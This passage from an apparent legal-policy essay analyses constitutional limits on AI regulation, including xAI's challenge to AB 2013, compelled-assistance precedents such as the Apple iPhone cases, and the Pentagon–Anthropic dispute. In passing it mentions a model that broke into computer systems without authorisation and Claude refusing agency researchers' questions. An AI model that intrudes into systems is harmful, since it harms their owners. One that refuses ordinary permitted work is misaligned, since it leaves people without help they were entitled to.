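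- It takes property without payment, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. Trade secrets are valuable because rivals don't know them, so publishing them destroys their value.
- It is too vague to give fair notice of what it requires. It doesn't define "dataset", and its list of topics isn't exhaustive.

Bernal ruled against xAI on 4 March 2026. The property claim failed at this stage because xAI had not alleged enough facts. It had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. A company therefore has to describe a secret to prove that it has one, but courts can let it file the description under seal. Bernal also doubted that the word "dataset" was unclear to xAI, since the company used it throughout its complaint.

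xAI came closest on speech. Bernal found "a distinct possibility" that it would win on that claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood.

The refusal means that California can enforce AB 2013 against xAI while the case continues. As Loring (2026) stresses, it doesn't mean that the law is constitutional. xAI can still gather evidence about its datasets and win at trial. A trial judge's order also doesn't bind other judges, so another developer could bring the same challenge elsewhere with better facts.

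xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Its brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by 28 November.

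The appeal matters more than Bernal's order because a published Ninth Circuit opinion binds every federal trial court in the circuit's nine states, even at this early stage of a case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so judges there could disagree with the ruling, but developers would cite it.

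### How the level of scrutiny decides cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts vary how much a state must prove according to the kind of speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive. This is the usual test for a law that makes someone deliver a particular message.
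- Under intermediate scrutiny, which comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. It applies to commercial speech, whose core is advertising.
- Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial information about what a business sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Most such laws survive.

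Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but omitted that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission because he had little constitutional interest in withholding factual information about his own terms.

California relied on *Zauderer* and lost in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). The state had required licensed clinics run by opponents of abortion to post a notice that California offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a rule that unlicensed centres disclose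 their lack of a licence. Although this was a simple fact about the centres themselves, one that put "Choose Life" on a billboard would have had to add a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages. A factual disclosure requirement can therefore still fail if it is too burdensome.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social network challenged a California law that made large platforms report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement made companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law probably failed that test.

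Bernal distinguished AB 2013 from the platform law and treated the training data summaries as commercial speech because customers can use them to choose between models. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He might have been inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

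At trial, California may have to show that the summaries help people make decisions, because consumers' curiosity is not generally a substantial interest in itself. xAI reasonably argues that few people who ask a chatbot for recipes will read a summary of its training data, so a hospital choosing a model is a better example for the state.

The Ninth Circuit's climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (9 November 2026), is the most useful guide for drafting an AI law. It concerned two California disclosure laws for large companies, one on greenhouse gas emissions and one on climate-related financial risk. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court treated three kinds of information. Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because the court treated these reports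 as commercial speech. They probably cannot be made to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, partly because they would have to rely on estimates. The requirement to report climate-related financial risk probably fails too, because companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how these should change their business.

Like Bernal's order, this ruling was preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett would have blocked the whole emissions law, reasoning that facts don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

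### A 72-hour report and a compulsory evaluation

Suppose a state passes two laws for frontier developers. The first, an incident law, requires a developer to send a confidential report to a state office within 72 hours of discovering that its model has entered someone else's computer system without permission. The developer must report when this happened, which systems the model entered and what the model did there. It must also give its opinion on whether the event has increased the risk of a catastrophe.

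Under the evaluation law, the same office can order a developer to let state-appointed experts examine a model's weights on the developer's servers for up to 30 days. The law covers unreleased models. A developer that refuses owes $1 million a day from the date of the order.

The first three items in the report are like the figures a company discloses about its own emissions. The opinion about catastrophe is much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it requires a prediction on a politically disputed subject. SB 53's test of "materially increased catastrophic risk" raises a less obvious version of the same problem. A legislature could avoid this problem, and most of the vagueness problem, by requiring only facts from the developer's logs.

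The incident law should also contain a severability clause, a provision that the rest of a law stays in force if courts strike down part of it. Otherwise, one badly chosen question could put the whole law at risk. The climate case is going back to the trial court, which will decide whether the emissions law can survive without its rules on suppliers and customers.

The evaluation law raises a smaller speech problem. Letting experts run a model is mainly conduct, even if engineers have to answer their questions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court reasoned the same way about a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters, even though university staff had to send emails and post notices for them. The state would have a weaker case if it made the developer endorse the experts' conclusions. It can avoid this problem by publishing the conclusions itself.

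### Is a confidential report different from publication?

Reporting an incident to one official does not require a developer to show its customers the state's words. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit discussed whether this difference changes the constitutional test. Oregon makes drug companies report why they raised certain prices, along with their costs and profits, and a state agency publishes what isn't a trade secret.

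The drug companies argued that courts should treat a report to the government like a statement to the public. Strict scrutiny would then apply unless the report counted as commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply only if the law requires a report to contain a political or ideological statement.

The Ninth Circuit preferred Oregon's approach. It noted that companies already report executive pay, chemical use and injuries from medical devices, and that other appeals courts had not treated routine reports as compelled messages. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), for example, a court held that a tax form about cash payments required a person only to inform the government, not to spread a message he disagreed with. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riley* (1988) also helps Oregon. North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of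 the money reached charity, but it could collect the figures and publish them itself.

But the court did not have to choose, because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny anyway. The choice would matter a great deal for the incident law. Under the drug companies' approach, a state avoids strict scrutiny only by linking the report to an actual or possible sale. That is hard when the intruder was an experimental model that nobody could buy, as in the Medicare breach. Confidentiality makes it harder still, because a report that customers never see can't help them choose. The state would have more trouble defending a confidential report than a public one, even though the confidential report is less of a burden. This odd result is a good reason to prefer Oregon's approach.

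Even under strict scrutiny, the state would have a better case than California had for its climate disclosure rules. According to Morrison Foerster, those rules failed partly because California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or estimated emissions itself, but officials cannot estimate an intrusion they have never heard of. Developers sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily, but OpenAI's delay in telling Australia shows why a state might not want to depend on this.

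Keeping compelled reports confidential doesn't solve every problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess, in confidential reports, whether their services might harm children. States also sometimes leak confidential information. California required charities to file forms listing their major donors and promised to keep them secret, but accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), though on grounds of freedom of association, which an incident report rarely threatens. If a state leaked a report describing an unrepaired security flaw, the leak could do more damage than the original intrusion.

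### Searches without a judge

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches of business premises and records as well as homes. If a business turns an inspector away, the inspector generally needs a warrant, which is easier to get than one in a criminal case. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Supreme Court held that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that they had picked the business under a neutral general plan.

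"Closely regulated" industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers visited a junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the owner's licence and his record of cars and parts. He had neither, so they searched the yard and found stolen vehicles. The Court held that the search was lawful without a warrant. It set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
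- Inspections without warrants are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck this down 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. It had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. The Court held that licensing and hygiene rules were not enough to put hotels in the same group.

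AI development has been regulated for much less time than hotels have. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court said that history could not be the only test, because dangerous new industries such as nuclear power would then escape warrantless inspection just because they were new. In *Patel*, the Court also treated inherent danger as important. A court might eventually allow warrantless inspections of frontier developers, as the Court has for mines and gun dealers, but a legislature would be unwise to count on it.

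The evaluation law as written has the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance. A developer that spent 20 days asking a judge to review the order, and lost, would owe $20 million. The legislature could fix this by delaying the daily penalty until a judge had ruled, or by having officials get a warrant first. It could keep an exception for emergencies.

While the judge considers the order, the developer could replace the model with a weaker version, a problem that doesn't arise with hotel registers. The law could require the developer to file a cryptographic hash of the weights on the first day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the hash. The experts could later use the hash to confirm that they had the right model, and it would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

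The incident law is much less vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment objection to reporting large cash transactions. A demand for records must still be relevant and reasonably limited. Requiring the three facts in the incident report easily meets that standard, but requiring developers to attach every log from the past year might not.

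### When access takes property

The leading case on trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned data that pesticide companies gave the federal government so that they could sell their products. Whether disclosing the data was a taking that required compensation depended on what the companies had reason to expect when they submitted it. Before 1972 the law promised no secrecy, so they had no claim. Between 1972 and 1978 it did promise secrecy, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew that the government might disclose their safety data and could choose whether to apply on those terms, so disclosure was not a taking.

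This helps explain why the Institute for Law & AI thinks AB 2013's coverage of older models could strengthen xAI's claim. A developer that assembled a dataset in 2022 could not have known about a statute California passed in 2024. xAI's claim is weaker for datasets it has assembled since the statute passed, and for every dataset, old or new, it must show that a high-level summary would reveal a real secret.

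In the drug-pricing case, the Ninth Circuit also rejected a takings claim. Oregon's law lets the state publish a trade secret when the public interest requires it. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had published none. Judge Bea, who dissented on the speech claim, agreed on the takings claim because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception. PhRMA (2026), the drug companies' trade association, argued in a petition to the Supreme Court that this reasoning would rule out every takings claim by a manufacturer. That seems overstated, because the association had challenged the exception as a whole, and a company whose secret the state did publish could sue over that secret.

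The incident law takes little from a developer, because the fact that a model entered a network is rarely a trade secret and the report stays confidential. The evaluation law involves one of the most valuable secrets a developer has, but it stays secret if the experts work on the developer's servers and leave without a copy. A state that took its own copy would face a much stronger takings claim, especially if someone then stole that copy.

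A developer could also object to the physical access. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that gave union organisers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this was a taking, however short the visits were, because the state had taken away the owner's right to keep people out. xAI cites the case, but it fits the evaluation law better than AB 2013, which does not require xAI to let anyone onto its premises. Although *Cedar Point* concerned land, the Court had already held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that a physical taking can also involve movable property, such as raisins, and a developer could argue that this includes its servers.

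*Cedar Point* makes an exception for most health and safety inspections. The government may require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, if the access is related to the risk and roughly proportionate to it. Evaluating a model before a company sells it would probably qualify if the state created a licence or registration and made access a condition of it. The invented law creates neither. It is most vulnerable to challenge where it covers models that a company only uses internally, because the company isn't asking the state for permission to sell anything.

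The state could require a licence to run very powerful models, but *Horne* limits that strategy. The Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could withhold until farmers gave up part of their crop. It described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information about their hazards. Much would therefore depend on whether judges thought frontier models were hazardous, like the pesticides in *Monsanto*, or closer to an ordinary product like raisins. The moral argument about market conditions also depended on how risky the models are.

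Losing a takings case wouldn't necessarily end the evaluations either, because the Constitution allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. The state might be able to afford thirty days of computing time and some engineers' wages, but a leaked model could cost it billions.

### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. A developer might object that an incident report is a confession, since reporting that a model entered a network without permission may lead prosecutors to the people who ran the model.

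Corporations can't make this objection, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that only human beings have the privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it added that a person who holds a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, though prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. An engineer can still refuse to answer questions that would incriminate her personally, but under *United States v. Kordel* (1970) the company must then find someone else to answer. The incident law should therefore put the duty on the company, not on a named employee who may have caused the accident.

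An individual developer would have the privilege against self-incrimination. The closest case is *California v. Byers* (1971). A California law required drivers in accidents that damaged property to stop and give their names and addresses. Jonathan Byers, charged with unsafe overtaking and failing to stop, argued that stopping would have helped to convict him. He lost 5–4. Four justices thought the law applied to drivers in general, who are not a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities", and that giving a name is a neutral act. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, accepted that the risk of incrimination was real but thought the state's need for the information outweighed it.

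Like the driving law, the incident law is mainly meant to deal with damage, and most AI development, like most driving, is legal. But the incident law requires much more than a name. A person who reports which systems his model entered, and what it did there, may be supplying most of the evidence against himself. The law also applies only after an unauthorised entry, which is close to the definition of a computer crime. That makes it look more like the federal gambling tax in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), which required gamblers to register with the government when almost every state had banned what they did. The Court held that they could refuse to register.

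A legislature can remove the objection by barring prosecutors from using a person's report, or any evidence it leads them to, against that person. The California Supreme Court had read a similar restriction into the driving law before the U.S. Supreme Court decided it wasn't necessary. The state would give up very little by adding this restriction to the incident law, because hardly any individual can afford to train a frontier model.

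The evaluation law is safer from a self-incrimination challenge, even one brought by an individual. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not protect the contents of papers that a person created voluntarily before the government asked for them. A developer trains a model for its own reasons, so the weights are not compelled testimony, whatever the experts find in them. But an individual could refuse an order to explain in writing why the model behaved dangerously if the explanation might incriminate him.

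## Compelled technical assistance, from Apple to Anthropic

A developer that hands over logs or lets experts examine a model mostly provides things it already has. Sometimes a government wants new work, such as software nobody has written or a model trained to behave differently. Repairing the damage after an incident can also involve some new work. The fullest legal arguments about compelling such work concern two locked iPhones, and the most recent dispute concerns the US military's use of Anthropic's Claude.

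### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction, as long as these fit established legal principles. Judges use it where no other statute applies. In 2003, for example, a court in Maryland used it to make the owner of an apartment complex give security camera footage to agents who had an arrest warrant.

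The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court order for pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. The telephone company told agents which wires to use but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices discreetly. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a judge could order the company to help. It relied mainly on three factors:

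- **Connection.** The company was not far removed from the crime, because the suspects were probably using its lines to commit it.
- **Burden.** The work took little effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the company used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud.
- **Necessity.** The FBI had found no other way to carry out the surveillance.

The Court also noted that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and that Congress clearly approved of pen registers. The case therefore shows that a court can order a modest amount of routine help, but it is much weaker support for ordering a company to invent something.

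### Two locked iPhones

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, then died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, and the county that owned it agreed to a search. But nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

In February 2016, before Apple had a chance to respond, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered the company to help the FBI by writing software that would turn off the erasing function, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter them. According to Apple's published figures, each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so with this software the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

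The two sides disagreed about every factor. The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the phone because iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed with a secret key. Apple replied that it had no more to do with the crime than General Motors has to do with a fraudster who drives a company car to work.

On the burden, Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks, which the government thought trivial for a company with about 100,000 employees. Apple's real concern was what would happen afterwards. Prosecutors elsewhere had hundreds of locked phones and would want the same help, and a thief who obtained the software might adapt it to open other people's phones. The government answered that Apple could design it to work on only one phone and keep it on its own premises. (Apple also objected that an order to write code was compelled speech.)

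In practice, necessity was the deciding factor. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it had opened the phone and dropped the case. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that, before the government went to court, an FBI unit had known of a vendor that was nearly 90% of the way to a solution. The official who sought Apple's help had apparently not been told. A company can rarely check the government's claim that no one else can help, so a judge should ask the government to show what else it has tried.

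The Brooklyn case required less work from Apple but went worse for the government. Agents wanted data from the iPhone of Jun Feng, a defendant in a methamphetamine case. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could extract data with tools it already had. According to the government, Apple had obeyed at least 70 similar orders. This time Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked Apple for its views, and Apple objected.

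On 29 February 2016 Orenstein refused to order Apple to help, mainly because Congress had debated requiring companies like Apple to give this kind of help and had not done so. In his view, a court that used a general statute to impose that requirement would be doing Congress's job. The government replied that nothing could be inferred from Congress's silence, since the All Writs Act exists for situations Congress has not addressed.

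Orenstein also thought the three factors favoured Apple. Selling Feng a phone did not connect Apple to his drug dealing, and the government had made inconsistent statements about whether it could open such phones without Apple. Apple did not ordinarily bypass its customers' locks, whereas the telephone company already used pen registers in its business. The government asked a district judge to overrule him but withdrew the request in April, after somebody gave investigators the passcode.

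No appeals court ruled in either case, so the Act's reach is still uncertain. A judge could probably use it to make an AI developer retrieve a suspect's conversations if no other law covered them. An order to retrain a model would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because it would involve far more labour than leasing a telephone line.

### Why courts rarely order people to work

Courts are reluctant to make anyone perform personal services, even someone who has signed a contract to do so. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing only at one London theatre and then accepted a better offer from another. An English court forbade her to sing at the second theatre but would not order her to sing at the first. American courts follow the same approach, mainly because a judge cannot easily tell whether a reluctant singer is doing her best, people who no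 longer trust each other work badly together, and forced work is too much like servitude.

The last reason has a constitutional basis in the United States, where the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect let the state convict workers for leaving a job after taking an advance on their wages. The ban has exceptions for traditional public duties. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Court allowed Florida to make men work on the roads for six days a year.

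An order to Apple would not have breached the ban, because it was addressed to the company, which could choose which employees to assign, but the reasons behind the rule still matter. The *New York Times* reported in March 2016 that some Apple engineers were considering refusing the work or resigning. A fine can press a company to find replacements, but only a few people may know the system well enough to do the job. A court would also struggle to tell whether they had done it well. If Apple had delivered software that failed on Farook's phone, the judge would have needed another expert to say whether the failure was deliberate.

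Handing over existing property avoids these problems, but it isn't always the milder demand. In a footnote to its reply, the government suggested that Apple could instead surrender its source code and signing key and let the FBI write the software. This would have taken Apple's engineers almost no time, but it would have given the FBI the ability to make software that any iPhone would accept. Similarly, an AI developer might rather spend a month running tests for the government than give it a copy of a model's weights in an afternoon.

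### Statutes that require assistance

Legislatures can decide in advance what technical help companies must give, a question left to the courts in the Apple cases. In the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police with a court order can tap. The Federal Communications Commission extended this duty to broadband providers and some internet telephone services in 2005. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each day it fails to comply. Congress also authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

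Apple relied on limits in CALEA. The law does not let officials dictate the design of a company's equipment, and it exempts online "information services". A carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the means to undo it.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers many more companies, including those that provide electronic services to people in Australia. An AI developer with Australian users probably falls within it. The law creates three instruments:

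- A **technical assistance request** asks for voluntary help.
- A **technical assistance notice** requires help that the company can already give.
- A **technical capability notice** requires the company to build something new. The attorney-general issues it, with the communications minister's approval.

When the law passed, the maximum penalty for a company that defied a notice was about A$10 million. The notices may serve only certain purposes, such as investigating serious crimes or protecting national security. Each demand must be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible, and the company can normally recover its reasonable costs.

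The law's most distinctive safeguard bars any notice from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or leave an existing one unrepaired. The definition covers weaknesses that affect a whole class of technology but not one introduced only into a particular person's device. That line is hard to draw, as in the San Bernardino case, where software for a single phone looks like a targeted weakness but Apple feared that others could adapt it. The Australian law partly addresses this by forbidding help that is likely to endanger the security of other people's information, though officials and companies will often disagree about how likely that is.

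Outsiders can also misuse a capability built for officials. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into telecommunications networks and copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. A system that lets officials shut down a developer's agents or read their logs would need protection from similar misuse.

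### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Two of its powers could apply to AI developers.

The first is the president's power to issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a contract needed for "national defense" and fill it before its other orders. The Act defines the term to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a large developer, but the risk of prison might deter its executives from disobeying. Regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.

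The second is the power to demand information. The government can require reports, issue subpoenas and inspect records when it needs to do so to administer the Act. President Biden relied on this power in his executive order on AI of October 2023. The order required companies training models above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several states later adopted, to tell the government about:

- their training plans
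- who owned the models' weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of safety tests.

In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Act to compel such reports, and in September the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

Critics of the reports argued that Congress meant the Act for finding out what industry could produce for defence, not for supervising products that nobody had offered to the military. The government could answer that officials can't plan for defence without knowing what the most capable models can do, including in an enemy's hands. No court decided who was right. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president was able to end it on his first day without a vote in Congress.

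### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

Thirteen months later, the government threatened to use the same Act to get a developer to drop safety restrictions. The main facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which separates what the parties agreed on from what they disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not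 account for the surveillance that AI would make possible.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would treat it as essential to national security.

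Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. As far as the public record shows, the government never invoked the Act. Instead it took three other steps:

- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some of them to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
- The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes, which let it exclude the company's products from certain government contracts.

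The president also demanded that Anthropic help during the phase-out, warning of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the government did not have to test whether it could enforce the demand.

### Could the Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

The answer depends partly on what removing the restrictions would have involved. Lin found that the two bans on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Removing them would then have meant deleting two clauses. A priority order to delete them would have required no skilled work, though Anthropic could have replied that the clauses were among its regular terms of sale.

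But training can also stop a model from doing something, just as a contract can. The appeals court in Washington that heard Anthropic's other case relied on the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" through training. If the model refused a task, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a different one. Anthropic could then have called this a service it didn't provide, which the regulations would have let it decline. The government could have answered that training models is Anthropic's business and that the company had already made special versions for national security customers.

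Even if the government had won that argument, it would have faced the same problem the FBI might have faced with Apple. Engineers who believe a model is too unreliable to fire weapons are unlikely to do a good job if they are forced to train it for that purpose, and their employer could blame any failure on the limits of the technology.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March because the two designations rested on different statutes. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government should have heard the company before imposing them. She also held that the designation before her was invalid, because the statute concerned sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". But she did not require the Pentagon to keep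 using Claude.

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

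The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the surrounding words showed that Congress meant hostile or deceptive manipulation, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

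The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin noted that the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal, that Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and that the Pentagon complained in its risk memo about the company's hostility in the press. She added that the senior official who signed the memo wrote to Amodei two days later, on 4 March, that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit thought the contract dispute was the cause, since the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years.

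Each explanation fits some of the measures better than others. A dispute over terms is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but a poor one for the wider bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) observed in March that those bans would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

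The wider measures remain blocked, but the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. It has stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case.

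### The government's case

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable in principle, because soldiers who rely on a model in combat could die if it refuses a lawful order. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted two pieces of evidence that this could happen: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

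Lin's account makes both cases look less serious. In the first, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the technology, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before installing it. Such tests would catch many refusals, though they could not cover every order a soldier might give.

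The government also made an argument about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress decides what the military may do, but nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement for a think tank that supported the government, Thayer objected that a supplier of critical technology had reserved control over lawful military operations. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander would understandably want another supplier.

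These are good arguments for buying from someone else, but much weaker arguments for letting the government compel Anthropic to sell. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Hegseth said that they had never raised such concerns. Creating a risk is a reason to make a developer report its model's break-in, but that reason doesn't apply here, because refusing to sell a service exposes nobody to a danger that the company created. A libertarian would defend both Anthropic's right to refuse and the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere.

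### Keeping a safety power to its purpose

Between 2023 and 2026 one administration used the Defense Production Act to learn about the dangers of AI models, and another threatened to use it to remove limits that a developer considered necessary for safety. Both said they were protecting national security. Anyone writing a law that lets the government compel help for safety should therefore draft it with the expectation that later officials will try to use the power for something else.

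A statement of purpose won't be enough. Suppose a law let an agency order "any technical assistance needed to protect the public from dangerous AI". A later official could decide that a model is dangerous because it refuses to help the police monitor protesters, and order the developer to remove the refusal. The developer could sue, but judges often defer to the government on security. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit thought it should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour for that reason.

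Narrow wording gives better protection. The two designations arose from the same dispute, but the government lost under the statute that refers to an "adversary" and won under the one that refers to "any person". Different courts decided the two cases, though the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. A safety law could list the tasks an agency may order, such as preserving logs, tracing what an AI agent did or shutting it down, so that officials could not use the law to order anything else.

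The law could also follow Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses by prohibiting orders that require a developer to weaken a safeguard in a model that other people use. This prohibition would need an exception for evaluators, who could work on an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

Such limits would not stop officials from using other powers to get what the safety law forbids. The government didn't need an assistance statute to pressure Anthropic, because it could cancel contracts and frighten the company's customers. Lin reports that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The courts took 27 days to suspend the measures and six months to rule against them, and a smaller company might have given in before then.

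Anthropic would also not have been safer if legislatures had avoided creating safety powers. Hegseth based his threat on a 1950 statute and the designations on supply-chain laws, none of which Congress had written to make AI safe. A narrow law on reporting or assistance would have added little to what he could already threaten.

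## Whether high stakes justify enforcement

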